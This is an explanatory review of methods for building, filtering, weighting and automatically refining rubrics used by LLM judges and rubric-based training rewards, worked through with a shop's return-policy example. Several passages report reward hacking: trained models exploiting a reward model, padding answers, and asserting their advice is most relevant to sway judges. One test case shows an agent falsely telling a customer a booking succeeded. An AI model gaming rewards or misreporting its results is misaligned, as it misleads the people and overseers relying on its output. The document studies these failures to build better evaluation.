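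RRD reduces the weights of criteria that tend to pass and fail together:

w ∝ Σ^(−1/2) **1**

Σ is the covariance matrix of the criteria's scores on sample answers, and **1** is a column of ones. The calculation requires many sample answers but no human labels. With 20 criteria and eight answers, the estimated matrix has no inverse, so the formula can't be used without some adjustment.

Suppose the two tone criteria have a correlation of 0.9, neither is correlated with the return period, and all three have the same variance. Each tone criterion then gets 0.73 times the weight of the return period. A's score rises to 0.41 and B's falls to 0.59, so B still wins. Even as the correlation approaches 1, the two duplicates together keep about 1.41 times the weight of a single criterion. Deleting one of them works better, because A and B then tie at 0.5 and the shop can break the tie by giving the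 return period more weight.

The case for these weights rests on an upper bound for the probability that the combined verdict is wrong:

P(error) ≤ exp(−(wᵀμ)² / (2wᵀΣw))

μ measures how strongly each criterion's verdicts track the true preference, and Σ here is the covariance of the criteria's errors. If m criteria are equally good and have equal weights, and any two have errors with correlation ρ, they give the same bound as m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent criteria. Twenty criteria with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth only about 1.9 independent ones.

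However, RRD estimates Σ from scores, and scores can be correlated simply because good answers pass more criteria. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) had a judge model check search results against five yes-or-no criteria. The average correlation between criteria was 0.60, but it fell to 0.12 after the researchers accounted for each document's overall relevance. RRD's formula would reduce the weights of such criteria even though they mostly measure different things.

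In practice, the weights matter little. In the Meta tests, RRD's weights beat model-assigned weights by only 0.9 to 1.3 points. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, changed the weights while keeping the criteria and verdicts fixed. Switching from model-assigned weights to RRD's lowered accuracy by 1.0 point with one judge and raised it by 0.27 points with another.

Near-duplicates may also be worth keeping. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), which has a model write criteria from several roles, removes only exact copies, because a model asked to merge criteria may add its own bias and a point that comes up independently in several roles may be important. If the point is important, the shop can keep one criterion and raise its weight, so that anyone who reads the rubric can see the decision.

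### Rubricon: choosing a draft and adding to it

Filters can only remove criteria, so a pipeline that aims to fill gaps also needs a way to find new ones. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, combine the two. They collect five answers from a strong model and three from a weak one, then have a language model write five complete drafts. For each criterion c, they calculate the strong–weak edge:

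e(c) = strong answers' pass rate − weak answers' pass rate

In the shop's table, the edge is 0.8 − 0.33 = 0.47 for the return period, 0 for mentioning the headphones and −0.47 for the effortless return. Rubricon keeps the draft with the highest average edge and extends it in four steps:

1. It takes useful criteria from the four rejected drafts.
2. It lists the prompt's explicit requirements and writes criteria for any that the rubric misses.
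3. A model writes bad answers that the rubric might overlook. A separate reviewer, who sees only the task and the answer, identifies the defects, and a model turns them into criteria.
4. A model writes an answer that meets every criterion, and a reviewer looks for anything still missing.

The last step could repair the shop's draft. The answer "You have 30 days from delivery" meets the criterion on the return period, but a reviewer would notice that it doesn't tell the customer how to start a return. Rubricon then removes criteria with an edge below −0.10 and any that a model judges a weak or evasive answer could satisfy. "Sounds friendly" has an edge of −0.07, so it would pass the first check.

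To test the rubrics, Tkachenko and colleagues scored answers from eight other models, some of them newer than the one that wrote the rubrics. They compared the resulting rankings with those from expert rubrics on four benchmarks in finance, law, medicine and other fields. The average correlation was 0.428 for Rubricon and 0.393 for RRD, the best alternative. Choosing the best of five drafts raised the correlation only from 0.359 to 0.364. The two steps that use invented answers to expose weaknesses raised it from 0.362 to 0.395, pruning raised it to 0.408, and a second round of additions and pruning brought it to 0.428.

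The gain also carried over to training. Tkachenko and colleagues trained the same 9-billion-parameter model on HealthBench prompts with each kind of rubric. When responses to 500 held-out prompts were graded with physicians' rubrics, the version trained with Rubricon rubrics scored 4.5% higher than the version trained with RRD rubrics.

### Measurability and item response theory

*CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) addresses criteria that judges cannot apply consistently. It shows that an earlier method, which kept a criterion only if all judges agreed on every system's answer, rejects more criteria as a benchmark includes more systems. With three judges and ten systems, the method kept about 26% of criteria. At the same judge error rate, it would keep about 6.5% of the same criteria with 20 systems and 0.4% with 40.

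They replace it with a measurability score:

q = (1 + answers on which all judges agree) / (2 + all answers)

In the shop's table, "sounds friendly" scores (1 + 7)/(2 + 8) = 0.8 and "handles the request appropriately" scores 4/10 = 0.4. At a threshold of 0.8, the strictest in the study, the shop keeps the first criterion and drops the second. It could rewrite a contested criterion instead of dropping it. The score is informative only with at least three judges.

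On a set of legal tasks, this filter raised the judges' kappa against human labels from 0.604 to 0.743. Part of the increase comes from dropping the difficult criteria. On financial decision tasks, for example, the filter removed 338 of 624 criteria. Agreement among judges is also weak evidence that they are right. On the legal tasks, measurability correlated only weakly (0.127) with agreement with the human labels, and the judges passed 56% to 63% of items, while people passed 47%.

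CalibratedRubric then chooses among the remaining criteria with item response theory, which test designers use to estimate a student's ability from questions of varying difficulty. Here the AI systems are the students and the criteria are the questions. The basic curve gives the probability that a system with ability θ meets criterion j:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

b is the criterion's difficulty, the ability at which a system has a 50% chance of passing. a is its discrimination, which sets how steeply the chance rises around that point. Schmidt and colleagues fitted this curve to their search criteria, with documents as the students. Three of the five show how it works:

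| Criterion | Discrimination a | Difficulty b | Pass probability at θ = 0 | Information at θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The topic is clearly related to the query | 1.17 | −2.57 | 95% | 0.06 |
| The document directly answers the question | 1.16 | 0.71 | 31% | 0.29 |
| It treats the topic in depth | 0.69 | 4.12 | 6% | 0.02 |

The last column is the information, a²P(1 − P), which measures how much a verdict helps to locate θ. Zero on the θ scale is the average difficulty of all five criteria. A document at that level almost always passes the first criterion and almost always fails the third, so those verdicts add little information. But 79% of the documents were below −2.57, where the first criterion is more informative than the other two. The standard error of the estimated θ is 1/√(total information), where the total is the sum over all the criteria. CalibratedRubric picks criteria one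 at a time and gives less weight to information at ability levels that earlier choices already cover.

Chen and colleagues tested the selection on financial research reports from 15 systems. They ranked the systems using a small set of criteria and compared that ranking with one from a separate half of the criteria. To reach a correlation of 0.95 on decision tasks, they needed 49 selected criteria, compared with 131 random ones. On tasks about evidence, they needed 28, compared with 51. However, in five of their six datasets, statistical tests supported a simpler model in which every criterion has the same discrimination. The method therefore works mainly by choosing criteria of suitable difficulty. It also assumes that one main ability explains the verdicts, which may not hold for a rubric that mixes accuracy with tone.

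Statistical selection can also keep criteria that have nothing to do with the task. Qian and colleagues chose among rewritten criteria by how well they separated six sample answers and how consistently two judges scored them. Nearly 18% of the chosen criteria failed a check of their meaning. Checking the meaning before selection eliminated these criteria and gave the best average accuracy, but on difficult RubricBench pairs this was only 49.9%, compared with 48.1% for the original criteria and 50% for guessing. Their full method, which also splits criteria, beat a judge with no rubric by 1 to 10 points on six other sets of comparisons.

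### Learning criteria and weights from human labels

Support Vector Rubrics learns from human preferences which criteria matter. The name refers to support vector machines, classifiers whose boundary depends on the cases closest to it. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, started with 36,591 preference pairs from a dataset called HelpSteer3. A model proposed criteria that distinguish the better answer from the worse one, and software collected them in a shared bank of about 1,000. A small neural network learned which criteria suit each prompt. The preference for one answer over another is

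F = Σ αᵢ wᵢ zᵢ

αᵢ is the criterion's relevance to the prompt, wᵢ is its learned importance, and zᵢ runs from −1.25 to 1.25 depending on which answer does better. Training minimises ln(1 + e^(−F)), where a positive F favours the answer people preferred.

For the shop's first pair, suppose "states the right return period" has α = 0.6 and w = 2, and "gives more detail" has α = 0.4 and w = 0.5. If A clearly wins on the first criterion and B on the second, F = 1.5 − 0.25 = 1.25. Because staff preferred A, the loss is 0.25. If they had preferred B, the loss would be 1.5, and training would shift weight towards the detail criterion. A further penalty makes the network less likely to select near-duplicates together.

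After each round, the method focuses on pairs that it gets wrong or gets right only by a narrow margin. A model writes new answers that look plausible but are worse than the preferred one, and proposes criteria that tell them apart. Software then removes duplicates and criteria that contribute little. The set of criteria stops changing after three rounds, and the judge uses six of them per prompt.

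On RubricBench, GPT-OSS-120B scored 82.8% with these criteria, 59.0% with rubrics it wrote itself and 83.1% with human rubrics. Giving the six selected criteria equal weights lowered the score to 64.3%. Weights mattered far more here than in the tests of RRD, probably because they were based on tens of thousands of human choices.

The advantage almost disappeared on three other benchmarks, where accuracy averaged 87.2% with the learned criteria and 87.0% with no rubric. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the judge already doing well on those benchmarks. Another possible reason is that RubricBench takes some of its pairs from HelpSteer3, the source of the training data. They removed training examples that overlapped with the benchmarks, but the remaining examples may still reflect the same annotators' habits. On one benchmark's safety questions, the learned criteria lowered accuracy from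 83.3% to 72.4%.

Few companies have 36,591 labelled pairs, but *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), developed at Stanford and American Express, needs only about 80 human ratings. A model generates criteria and rubrics, and the software adds suitable measures from a library of 48. Partial least squares regression then finds the combination that best predicts the ratings and keeps the top five. The software drops generated criteria with negative weights because they are probably accidents of a small sample.

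The regression stays stable when criteria are correlated, but it does not prevent double counting. In the version Ryan and colleagues use, each criterion's weight is proportional to its correlation with the human ratings. If that correlation is 0.6 for the return period and 0.3 for each of the two tone criteria, the tone criteria together count as much as the return period. The shop should therefore remove duplicate criteria before running the regression.

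Ryan and colleagues compared AutoMetrics on five tasks with a judge model that received the human raters' original instructions. With Qwen3 32B, AutoMetrics raised the correlation with human ratings (Kendall's tau) from 0.272 to 0.382 on product descriptions but only from 0.334 to 0.342 on chat answers. With GPT-4o-mini on travel plans, which had 37 training examples, AutoMetrics scored −0.034 and the judge scored 0.199. They advise having domain experts remove criteria that match the ratings by coincidence.

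### What human labels add, and what filtering cannot supply

RubricBench allows a rough comparison between the two kinds of method. Without human preference labels, Rubricon chose the preferred answer 59.8% of the time and RRD 58.7%, even though Tkachenko and colleagues left out pairs with nearly equal scores. Support Vector Rubrics reached 82.8%. The judge models differed and the training data favoured Support Vector Rubrics, but these differences alone are unlikely to explain a gap of 23 points.

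Methods that need no labels can still remove empty, repetitive and unclear criteria before staff have labelled anything, so the shop can save its labels for deciding which criteria matter. With 80 to 100 ratings, it could then try a regression, provided it checks the result on answers that were not used to fit it.

None of the filters can restore a requirement that every draft left out, and Chen and colleagues state this limit for their own method. Even the large bank in Support Vector Rubrics lacked a necessary criterion. When a user asked for a self-introduction to be polished, the criteria favoured an answer with neat bullet points of advice over one that contained the revised text, because none of them checked whether the answer had done the task. Rubricon can invent missing criteria, but like any drafting method it is limited by its source material. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend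 that experts always review and improve the rubrics it produces, which they say still takes far less time than writing rubrics from scratch.

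## Improving general principles by automated search

Filtering and weighting apply to criteria that a model has already drafted. Software can also improve the general principles used to draft them, using human labels to decide which edits to keep.

### The search loop

A search of this kind has five steps:

1. Start from a seed rubric, usually one that people have written.
2. Have a model, the editor, propose changes. It can add a principle, delete one or modify one.
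3. Have a judge model decide a set of labelled preference pairs with each new version, and count how often it picks the answer that people preferred.
4. Keep the best versions.
5. Edit those, and continue until the scores stop rising or the budget runs out.

Suppose the shop's seed has two principles, "Prefer the answer that meets the user's needs" and "Prefer the more complete answer". The editor proposes three changes, and the judge tries each version on 50 development pairs:

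| Edit | Text | Correct pairs (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| None | The seed | 38 |
| Add | "A claim that the source documents do not support outweighs any other merit" | 43 |
| Delete | Without "Prefer the more complete answer" | 40 |
| Modify | "Prefer the more complete answer if the extra detail is accurate" | 42 |

The shop keeps the versions that scored 43 and 42 and has the editor work on both. The principle about completeness probably caused many of the seed's mistakes, because an answer that invents a courier pickup looks more complete.

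All 50 pairs are about returns, so this search would favour principles that help with returns. A search for general principles needs labelled pairs from many kinds of task.

### The meta-rubric in OpenRS

The most fully described search of this kind is part of the Open Rubric System (OpenRS), which Jia and colleagues released in February 2026. The search improves a text called the meta-rubric, which has about ten headings, including accuracy, efficiency, empathy and "surprise factor", with short guidance under each. This guidance includes putting the most important information first and correcting a mistaken user gently.

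For each pair of answers, a single prompt takes the judge through five steps:

1. Work out what the user wants.
2. Set red lines for this question: safety risks, instructions the answer must not break, and facts it must not get wrong.
3. List one to five decisive differences between the two answers, and label each a veto, core, important or a highlight.
4. Write criteria based on those differences, using the meta-rubric as a source of ideas.
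5. Compare the answers on each criterion.

The prompt has the judge look for differences between the answers before determining what a good answer would be like. For the headphones question, the judge would find that answer A gives 30 days and answer B gives 60, and that only B promises a pickup. There would be no reason to write "mentions the headphones", since both answers do.

The judge writes these criteria without seeing the human label, but Jia and colleagues concede that a model shown both answers may already prefer one and choose criteria that justify its preference.

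A veto keeps strengths from making up for a serious fault. Ordinary verdicts run from -2 to 2, but a veto scores 100 or -100. In the shop's earlier pairwise example, A led by 1.25 on three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 4. If the judge vetoes B for its invented terms, the score becomes (10 - 3 + 400)/12, or about 34, which B could not offset however warm it was. But a single mistaken veto also decides the whole comparison.

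### Training the editor

The search begins with four copies of an expert-written seed. In each round, a fairly small model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, writes eight edited versions of each, which makes 32 candidates. A larger model, Qwen3-235B, then uses each candidate to judge about 2,000 human-labelled pairs. The four most accurate candidates form the next "beam", the set that the smaller model edits in the following round.

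The editor receives only each candidate's total accuracy, not the pairs or the judge's mistakes. Jia and colleagues chose this to stop it from writing rules that fit particular examples, such as the tip about the plot of *Undertale* in Auto-Rubric's general principles. But a total score shows only that an edit failed, not why, and most edits from an untrained editor made the principles worse.

They therefore trained the editor during the search, using a variant of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Standard GRPO compares each attempt with the others in its group:

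advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group

Standard GRPO makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely, which causes trouble when most attempts fail. Suppose the current principles score 80%. Of 32 edits, two raise the score to 81%, six lower it to 78% and 24 lower it to 70%. The average is about 72%, so the six edits that scored 78% have a positive advantage even though they lowered the score, and the editor would be trained to make more edits like them.

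The variant learns only from the four best edits in each round. In this example, those would be the two real improvements and two of the harmful edits, so the filter excludes most of the harmful edits but not all. An untrained editor soon stopped finding improvements, and progress with standard GRPO was erratic. Training on the best four edits gave steadier and longer-lasting gains.

The published algorithm fills the next beam only with new candidates, which is an avoidable weakness. If the best version so far scores 86% and the best of the 32 edits scores 85%, the search loses the better text. The algorithm also returns the best version in the final beam, which may not be the best it found.

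### Cost and luck

With 32 candidates and 2,000 pairs, one round takes 64,000 comparisons, or 128,000 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Ten rounds would take 640,000 comparisons, or 1.28 million in both orders. For each comparison, the judge has to analyse the question, list differences and write criteria before it gives a verdict. Jia and colleagues call the search too expensive to repeat for every field, so they revise domain principles by hand.

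The winner's score is also likely to be too high. If a version's true accuracy is 85%, its measured accuracy on 2,000 pairs has a standard error of

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 2,000) = 0.008, or 0.8 percentage points.

The highest of 32 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.07 standard errors above the mean. If all 32 candidates were equally good and their errors were independent, the winner would therefore look about 1.7 points better than it was.

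The real effect is smaller because the search scores every candidate on the same pairs, so an unusually hard set lowers all the scores together and does not change which candidate comes first. If the candidates' errors had a correlation of 0.75, for example, the winner's advantage from luck would halve to about 0.8 points. But later rounds choose winners on the same pairs again, which gives the search more chances to overfit to them.

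Jia and colleagues describe these 2,000 pairs as held out, but they use them to choose the winning version, so the pairs act as a development set. The four benchmarks in the main results do not overlap with these pairs, so luck in that choice does not inflate the published accuracies.

Luck matters far more for a small team. With 50 pairs, the standard error is 5 points, and if errors were independent, the best of eight equally good edits would look about 7 points better than it is by chance. In the shop's table, the difference between 43 and 42 correct pairs means nothing, and even the rise from 38 to 43 is weak evidence of improvement. If the new principle fixed six pairs and broke one, an exact sign test gives p = 0.125, without correcting for the three edits tried.

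### What the refined principles added

Jia and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time, always with Qwen3-235B as the judge. They used RewardBench 2 and a set of about 1,200 Chinese-language pairs based on real users' votes:

| Version | RewardBench 2 | Chinese preference set |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 90.7% | 82.3% |
| No domain principles | – | 80.9% |
| Both answers visible, but no list of differences | 88.9% | 80.6% |
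| Criteria written from the prompt alone | 86.2% | 75.5% |
| Pointwise judging | 86.1% | 76.2% |
| Seed principles instead of refined ones | 85.4% | 74.6% |

The refined principles scored 5.3 points higher than the seed principles on RewardBench 2 and 7.7 points higher on the Chinese set, gains too large to be explained by chance alone. On the Chinese set, however, the full system also used principles that people added for that domain. If the seed version lacked them, the general search accounts for only 6.3 of the 7.7 points.

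In Jia and colleagues' results, the refined principles seem to help mainly when the judge can see both answers and decide which principles matter for that pair. When the judge wrote its criteria from the prompt alone, it did less than a point better with the refined principles than with the seed. These results do not really support the paper's conclusion that the principles contribute more than the procedure around them.

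Pairwise judging had its largest advantages, 4.6 and 6.1 points, on the two sets in the table. Its advantage was 1.9 points on RM-Bench and only 0.7 on JudgeBench. The comparison may slightly favour pairwise judging because the search had selected principles by how well they worked in pairwise comparisons.

Better principles cannot give a judge skills it lacks. With the same meta-rubric, the much smaller Qwen3-8B scored 89.5% on JudgeBench, close to the large model's 91.6%. But on the part of RewardBench 2 that requires checking exact instructions, Qwen3-8B scored 26.9%, while the large model scored 73.5%.

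The seed comparison covers only two of the four benchmarks and only one judge. That judge also scored the candidates during the search, so the refined principles may suit it particularly well. DeepSeek-V3.2 and gpt-oss-120b scored about 86% on RewardBench 2 with the refined principles, but without seed scores for those models, it is unclear how much the refinement helped. Jia and colleagues also did not test whether an editor that could read the judge's mistakes would have done better, or whether experts could have matched the search by spending a few more days on the seed.

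### How ties affect accuracy

Because OpenRS records a tie when the two orders give conflicting verdicts, its "accuracy" is ambiguous. Suppose a judge gets 66 of 100 pairs right and 14 wrong, and ties on the other 20:

| How ties count | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| As errors | 66% |
| As half correct | 76% |
| Left out | 82.5% |

On the Chinese set, Jia and colleagues report 82.3% accuracy and 20.1% ties. They do not explain how they counted ties, but they cannot have counted all of them as errors, because the two figures add up to more than 100%. If they excluded ties from the accuracy figure, the judge picked the preferred answer in only about 66% of all pairs.

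The best conventional reward model reached 79.6% on the same set, 2.7 points below OpenRS. Such a model gives each answer a single score and almost never ties, so its accuracy also covers the hard pairs. If OpenRS's score excludes ties, its lead may come from leaving out those pairs.

A search that counts ties as errors favours principles that make the judge decisive. If ties are left out instead, a version of the principles can raise its score by making the judge contradict itself on difficult pairs, because those pairs then drop out of the score. A team should decide how to treat ties before the search starts and report the tie rate with every accuracy figure.

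### Searches that read their errors

An editor that can read the judge's mistakes has much more information than one that sees only a total score. In the shop's case, it would see that the judge chose answer B over answer A and could immediately propose a principle about unsupported claims. But it may write a rule that fits only the examples it has seen, such as "prefer the answer that says 30 days".

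*SPLICE* (Acharya, Studans and colleagues, 2026) describes a search of this kind from Amazon Web Services that improves prompts in general. The team did not test it on rubrics, but its design addresses several weaknesses of the OpenRS search. A model reads both successes and failures and critiques each section of the text, covering what to move away from, what to move towards and what to preserve. The editor also receives a short history of recent critiques and how much the best score rose after each.

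The search chooses the beam from both the parents and their edited versions, so the best measured score never falls. It reserves some places for versions with a different parent, because otherwise the whole beam may consist of slight variations on one text. The team can also freeze sections so that the editor can't change them. For example, the shop could freeze its principle about unsupported claims and let the search rewrite the advice on tone.

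A penalty discourages the text from growing:

score = accuracy − λ × max(0, length / original length − 1)

Here λ sets the penalty for extra length. With λ = 0.02, a version 50% longer than the seed loses one percentage point. An edit that raises accuracy from 85.0% to 85.6% by adding that much text would score 84.6%, lower than the original.

On seven public benchmarks, SPLICE beat the strongest earlier method on four and matched it on three. Adding critiques to a simpler method, which writes several versions and keeps the best, raised accuracy by 1.2 to 1.7 points. This is fairly direct evidence that it helps to read the errors, though a rubric might respond differently from an ordinary prompt. Acharya and colleagues warn that the winner's validation score is biased upwards, for the same reason as in OpenRS. They also warn that freezing a section preserves its words but not necessarily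 the model's behaviour, since edits elsewhere can change how the model interprets it.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a project at Meta, used a search to correct judges that preferred machine writing. A model wrote a missing section of a research paper, and a judge compared it with the original human-written section. With no rubric, the judges preferred the model's text in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases. With rubrics from a meta-prompt (in effect, a meta-rubric) that GPT-5.6 had written, the model's text scored higher every time.

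The editor read the current meta-prompt, the average gap between human and model scores, and the examples where the model's text had wrongly scored higher than the human text, then proposed a revision. A length limit forced it to merge advice instead of only adding more. After seven rounds on sections from eight training papers, the gap on five validation papers had gone from -4.2 to a peak of +2.76, where the human text scored higher.

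The early rubrics listed everything a paper contained, which rewarded a model for summarizing the whole paper in each section. The later ones rewarded selecting material and writing concisely. Most of the change in scores came from the model's average, which fell from 7.6 to 2.7, while the human average rose from 3.4 to 5.0.

This search assumes that the human section is always better instead of using ordinary preference labels, so a rubric could succeed by detecting machine style regardless of quality. Li, Jin and colleagues checked for this with human papers of different quality. The human advantage over GPT-5.6 was 1.39 for the best papers, 0.95 for average ones and 0.37 for weak ones, which suggests that the rubrics at least partly measure quality. However, five papers are very few for choosing among versions, and four sections of one paper are not independent examples.

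The results also depended on the choice of editor. On average over three runs, Kimi K2.6 and Claude Opus 5 found rubrics that favoured the human text, while Muse Spark 1.1 struggled to do so.

*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem closer to the shop's. Its method, RubricForge, improves a rubric for judging AI agents that handle retail and airline customers. The true labels came from a program that had already checked whether each agent did what the customer needed. The editor read the cases the judge had got wrong, together with these labels, and had to describe visible evidence of success or failure. In one test case, the booking tool rejected the payment, but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded. The judge passed this agent under the original rubric and failed it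 under the revised one.

The search used only 208 judge calls. On 26 validation cases, agreement with the true labels rose from 65% to 77%, a difference of three cases. On the test set, the judge wrongly passed six of the 52 failures, down from nine. That is a third fewer, though Quinn and colleagues describe it as "about half as often", and the difference is again three cases (p = 0.248).

With either rubric, the judge also passed only two of the ten real successes. A judge that failed every agent would have been 84% accurate, compared with 77% for the judge using the revised rubric. The judge was a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and a stronger one might apply the same criteria more accurately. The experiment is too small to establish that the search reduces false passes, though Quinn and colleagues are right that a false pass can do more harm than a false failure.

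The searches differ in how much evidence they use to pick a version:

| Search | What the editor sees | Examples for checking versions | Can an old version survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Total accuracy | About 2,000 pairs | No |
| Acharya and colleagues | Critiques of successes and failures | Depends on the task | Yes |
| Li, Jin and colleagues | Failures and the average gap | Sections of 5 papers | Yes |
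| Quinn and colleagues | Failures with true labels | 26 cases | Yes |

An editor that reads errors can find a useful change from a few examples, but a team still needs many examples to confirm that the change helps. The shop has far too few labelled pairs for a search like Alibaba's, and its pairs cover only one subject. It would do better to start from published general principles and save its labels for its own domain rubric. If it tries a small search, it should keep the old version unless a new one is clearly better, and have someone check each new principle for rules that fit only the examples.

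### Criteria that change while a model trains

The searches above finish before anyone uses the principles. But when a rubric supplies the reward for training a model, the model's answers keep changing, and criteria that worked at the start may stop working. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three problems. The model may learn to earn rewards without doing what the criteria are meant to reward, it may start doing things that no criterion covers, or its answers may all score about the same, which leaves it nothing to learn from.

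OpenRS shows signs of the third problem. When Jia and colleagues used it as a training reward, the share of tied comparisons rose from about 30% to 45% in the first 70 steps and then levelled off. The resulting model still averaged 71.3 on five benchmarks, compared with 68.4 for a model trained with a conventional reward model, but nearly three-quarters of that gain came from a single benchmark.

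One remedy is to add criteria during training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a human-written rubric for each prompt. At every training step, a model compares eight answers from the model in training with eight from an earlier version, lists differences that the rubric does not cover, and turns them into about eight new weighted criteria. These count towards the reward along with the human-written criteria.

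New criteria can catch tricks that nobody foresaw and that a rubric written before training is therefore unlikely to forbid. In earlier work on rubric rewards, for example, models learned to state that "the following advice is the most relevant", and judges accepted the claim.

Rezaei and colleagues justify the method with a bound on how far an incomplete rubric can push training in the wrong direction:

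‖g_U − g_R‖ ≤ √(E‖∇ log π‖²) × Σ|wᵢ|

g_U is the update that a complete set of criteria would give, and g_R is the update from the rubric in use. The square root measures how strongly the probabilities of the model's answers respond to changes in its parameters. The sum covers the weights of the missing criteria. If the shop's rubric lacks only its criterion on invented terms, with a weight of -4, the sum is 4, and adding the criterion reduces it to 0. The bound assumes that each added criterion is correct and has the right weight. In practice a model chooses both, and no human label tells it which of the two answers is better.

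The method improved results by up to 8% over training with the original rubrics alone. Rezaei and colleagues tested the model on a separate set of prompts with fixed, human-written rubrics, so the added criteria could not directly raise its test scores.

*EVOLM* goes further and trains the rubric writer as well. Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EVOLM*, use one 8-billion-parameter model for both jobs. It spends 50 steps learning to write better answers and then 50 learning to write better rubrics, while a small judge with 1.7 billion parameters stays fixed. A rubric earns

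0.7 × (judge's score for the better answer − score for the worse answer) + 0.3 × format

where the format term is 1 if the judge can parse the rubric and 0 if not. If a rubric leads the judge to give the two answers 0.9 and 0.4, it earns 0.35 + 0.3 = 0.65. A vague rubric under which both answers score 0.8 earns only 0.3.

No person labels the better answer. In one of its three ways of making pairs, the method assumes that a recent answer beats one from 20 to 100 steps earlier. That is usually reasonable if training is going well. But if the model has started to pad its answers, the recent ones will be longer, and a rubric that rewards length will pick the recent answer every time, so the rubric writer would reinforce the padding.

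The resulting model averaged 69.3% on twelve benchmarks, many of them with checkable answers. A model trained with GPT-4.1's rubrics averaged 66.7%, and one trained with rubrics from the untrained 8-billion-parameter model averaged 67.5%, so training the rubric writer added less than two points. Its rubrics are still far from expert ones. On HealthBench, they ranked two answers the same way as physicians' rubrics 58.4% of the time. GPT-4.1's rubrics did so 52.5% of the time, and guessing would give about 50%.

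In the same experiment, a conventional reward model scored 86.4% on RewardBench 2, but the model trained with it averaged 59.7% on the twelve benchmarks, the lowest of all. Li, Xin and colleagues suggest that the trained model learned to exploit the reward. High accuracy on preference pairs, which the OpenRS search maximises, therefore does not guarantee a good training reward.

EvoRS revises both the criteria and the scoring method. If a model begins to invent statistics, for example, adding a criterion about evidence may barely lower its score when the judge gives one overall mark, but a fixed deduction for each invented figure would lower it. Every five training steps, a designer model reviews recent answers and their rewards to find a weakness in the current scoring, then proposes several repairs. EvoRS scores the same saved answers with the current version and with each repair, and adopts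 a repair only if it fixes the problem without disturbing scores that were already sound.

Li, Chen and colleagues tested this on writing and role-play, and included OpenRS in the comparison. All three judges rated the final model from EvoRS best, with gains over the starting model of 2.1 points in writing and 4.8 in role-play. Comparing rubric versions on identical answers is a good habit for any team, because it separates the effect of new wording from changes in the answers.

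### Why scores from different stages are not comparable

Once the criteria change, a higher score may mean a better model or an easier rubric. The paper-writing project at Meta shows how misleading such scores can be. Li, Jin and colleagues trained a model in two rounds and searched for new rubrics before each one. They then searched for a third set, which they used only for testing. On their scale the human text always scores 10:

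| Model | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After one round of training | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| After two rounds | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |

After one round of training, the same model scored 11.0 on the first set of rubrics, 7.0 on the second and 8.4 on the third. Someone who followed only the current rubrics would have seen its score rise from 8.1 to 11.0, then drop to 7.0 when the second set replaced the first, although the model had not changed. On the third set, the first round of training brought no improvement.

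Li, Jin and colleagues rank models by their lowest score across the three sets, so a model cannot rank first by doing well on only one. In a small blind test, the researchers compared sections for their own papers and preferred the trained model to the original in 16 of 18 cases. This is better evidence of improvement than the rubric scores, although the researchers doing the judging had also designed the method.

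The shop faces the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose its assistant averages 0.80 in April, and in May the shop adds the penalty for invented terms. May's answers average 0.74 under the new rubric, while April's answers average 0.66 when scored again with it. The assistant has therefore improved, even though its reported average fell. The shop can make this comparison only if it has saved April's answers.

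## Revising domain rubrics with expert reviewers

An automated search needs many labelled pairs to distinguish a real improvement from luck. Experts can revise a domain rubric with far fewer, because they can work out what went wrong by reading the cases where the judge model's verdicts differ from the human labels. But their time is expensive, and their standards may change as they read.

### The review procedure

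1. Run the current rubric on labelled development answers from the domain, and list every verdict on which the judge and the label differ.
2. Group these disagreements by what the answers have in common. One odd case rarely justifies an edit.
3. Decide for each group whether the rubric, the judge or the label is at fault.
4. Where the rubric is at fault, add, delete or reword a criterion so that it covers the whole group and similar cases to come.
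5. Show experts the old text, the new text and the cases behind the change, and have them approve, amend or reject it.
6. Score fresh labelled answers with both versions, and keep the new one only if it agrees better with the labels.

The fresh answers should come from a part of the development set that nobody read while writing the edit. The held-out set should not be used until the final test of the whole rubric.

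When the judge disagrees with a human label, the team can look for the cause by asking a colleague who has seen neither verdict to apply the criterion literally to the answer. If the colleague agrees with the label, the judge has probably misapplied a good criterion. If the colleague agrees with the judge, the original labeller should look at the answer again. If the labeller then changes their mind, the label was a mistake, but if they stand by it, the rubric is at fault.

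### One edit to the shop's rubric

Suppose the judge has checked 120 development answers against the criterion "The answer states that the customer has 30 days from delivery to return the item." Its verdict differs from the staff's label on 18 of them, which fall into four groups:

| What the answers have in common | Answers | Judge | Staff | At fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They give the right deadline as a date or as days left | 9 | unmet | met | Rubric |
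| They count the 30 days from the order date | 4 | met | unmet | Judge |
| They give 60 days | 3 | unmet | met | Label |
| They concern an order that came in two parcels | 2 | met | unmet, by two votes to one | Policy |

One of the first nine answers is "You have nine days left to return them." It fails the criterion as literally worded, but the staff would gladly send it. The criterion already specifies delivery, so fixing the judge's errors on answers that count from the order date requires a better judge or an example in the judge's prompt. The 60-day labels are accidental mistakes. For orders in two parcels, the policy does not specify which delivery starts the 30 days, and the shop has to decide this before anyone can write a criterion for it.

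When the shop corrects the three labels, it should also recheck some answers where the judge and staff agreed. If it checks only the disagreements, its corrections can only raise the judge's score, and it will miss any mistakes the judge and staff share.

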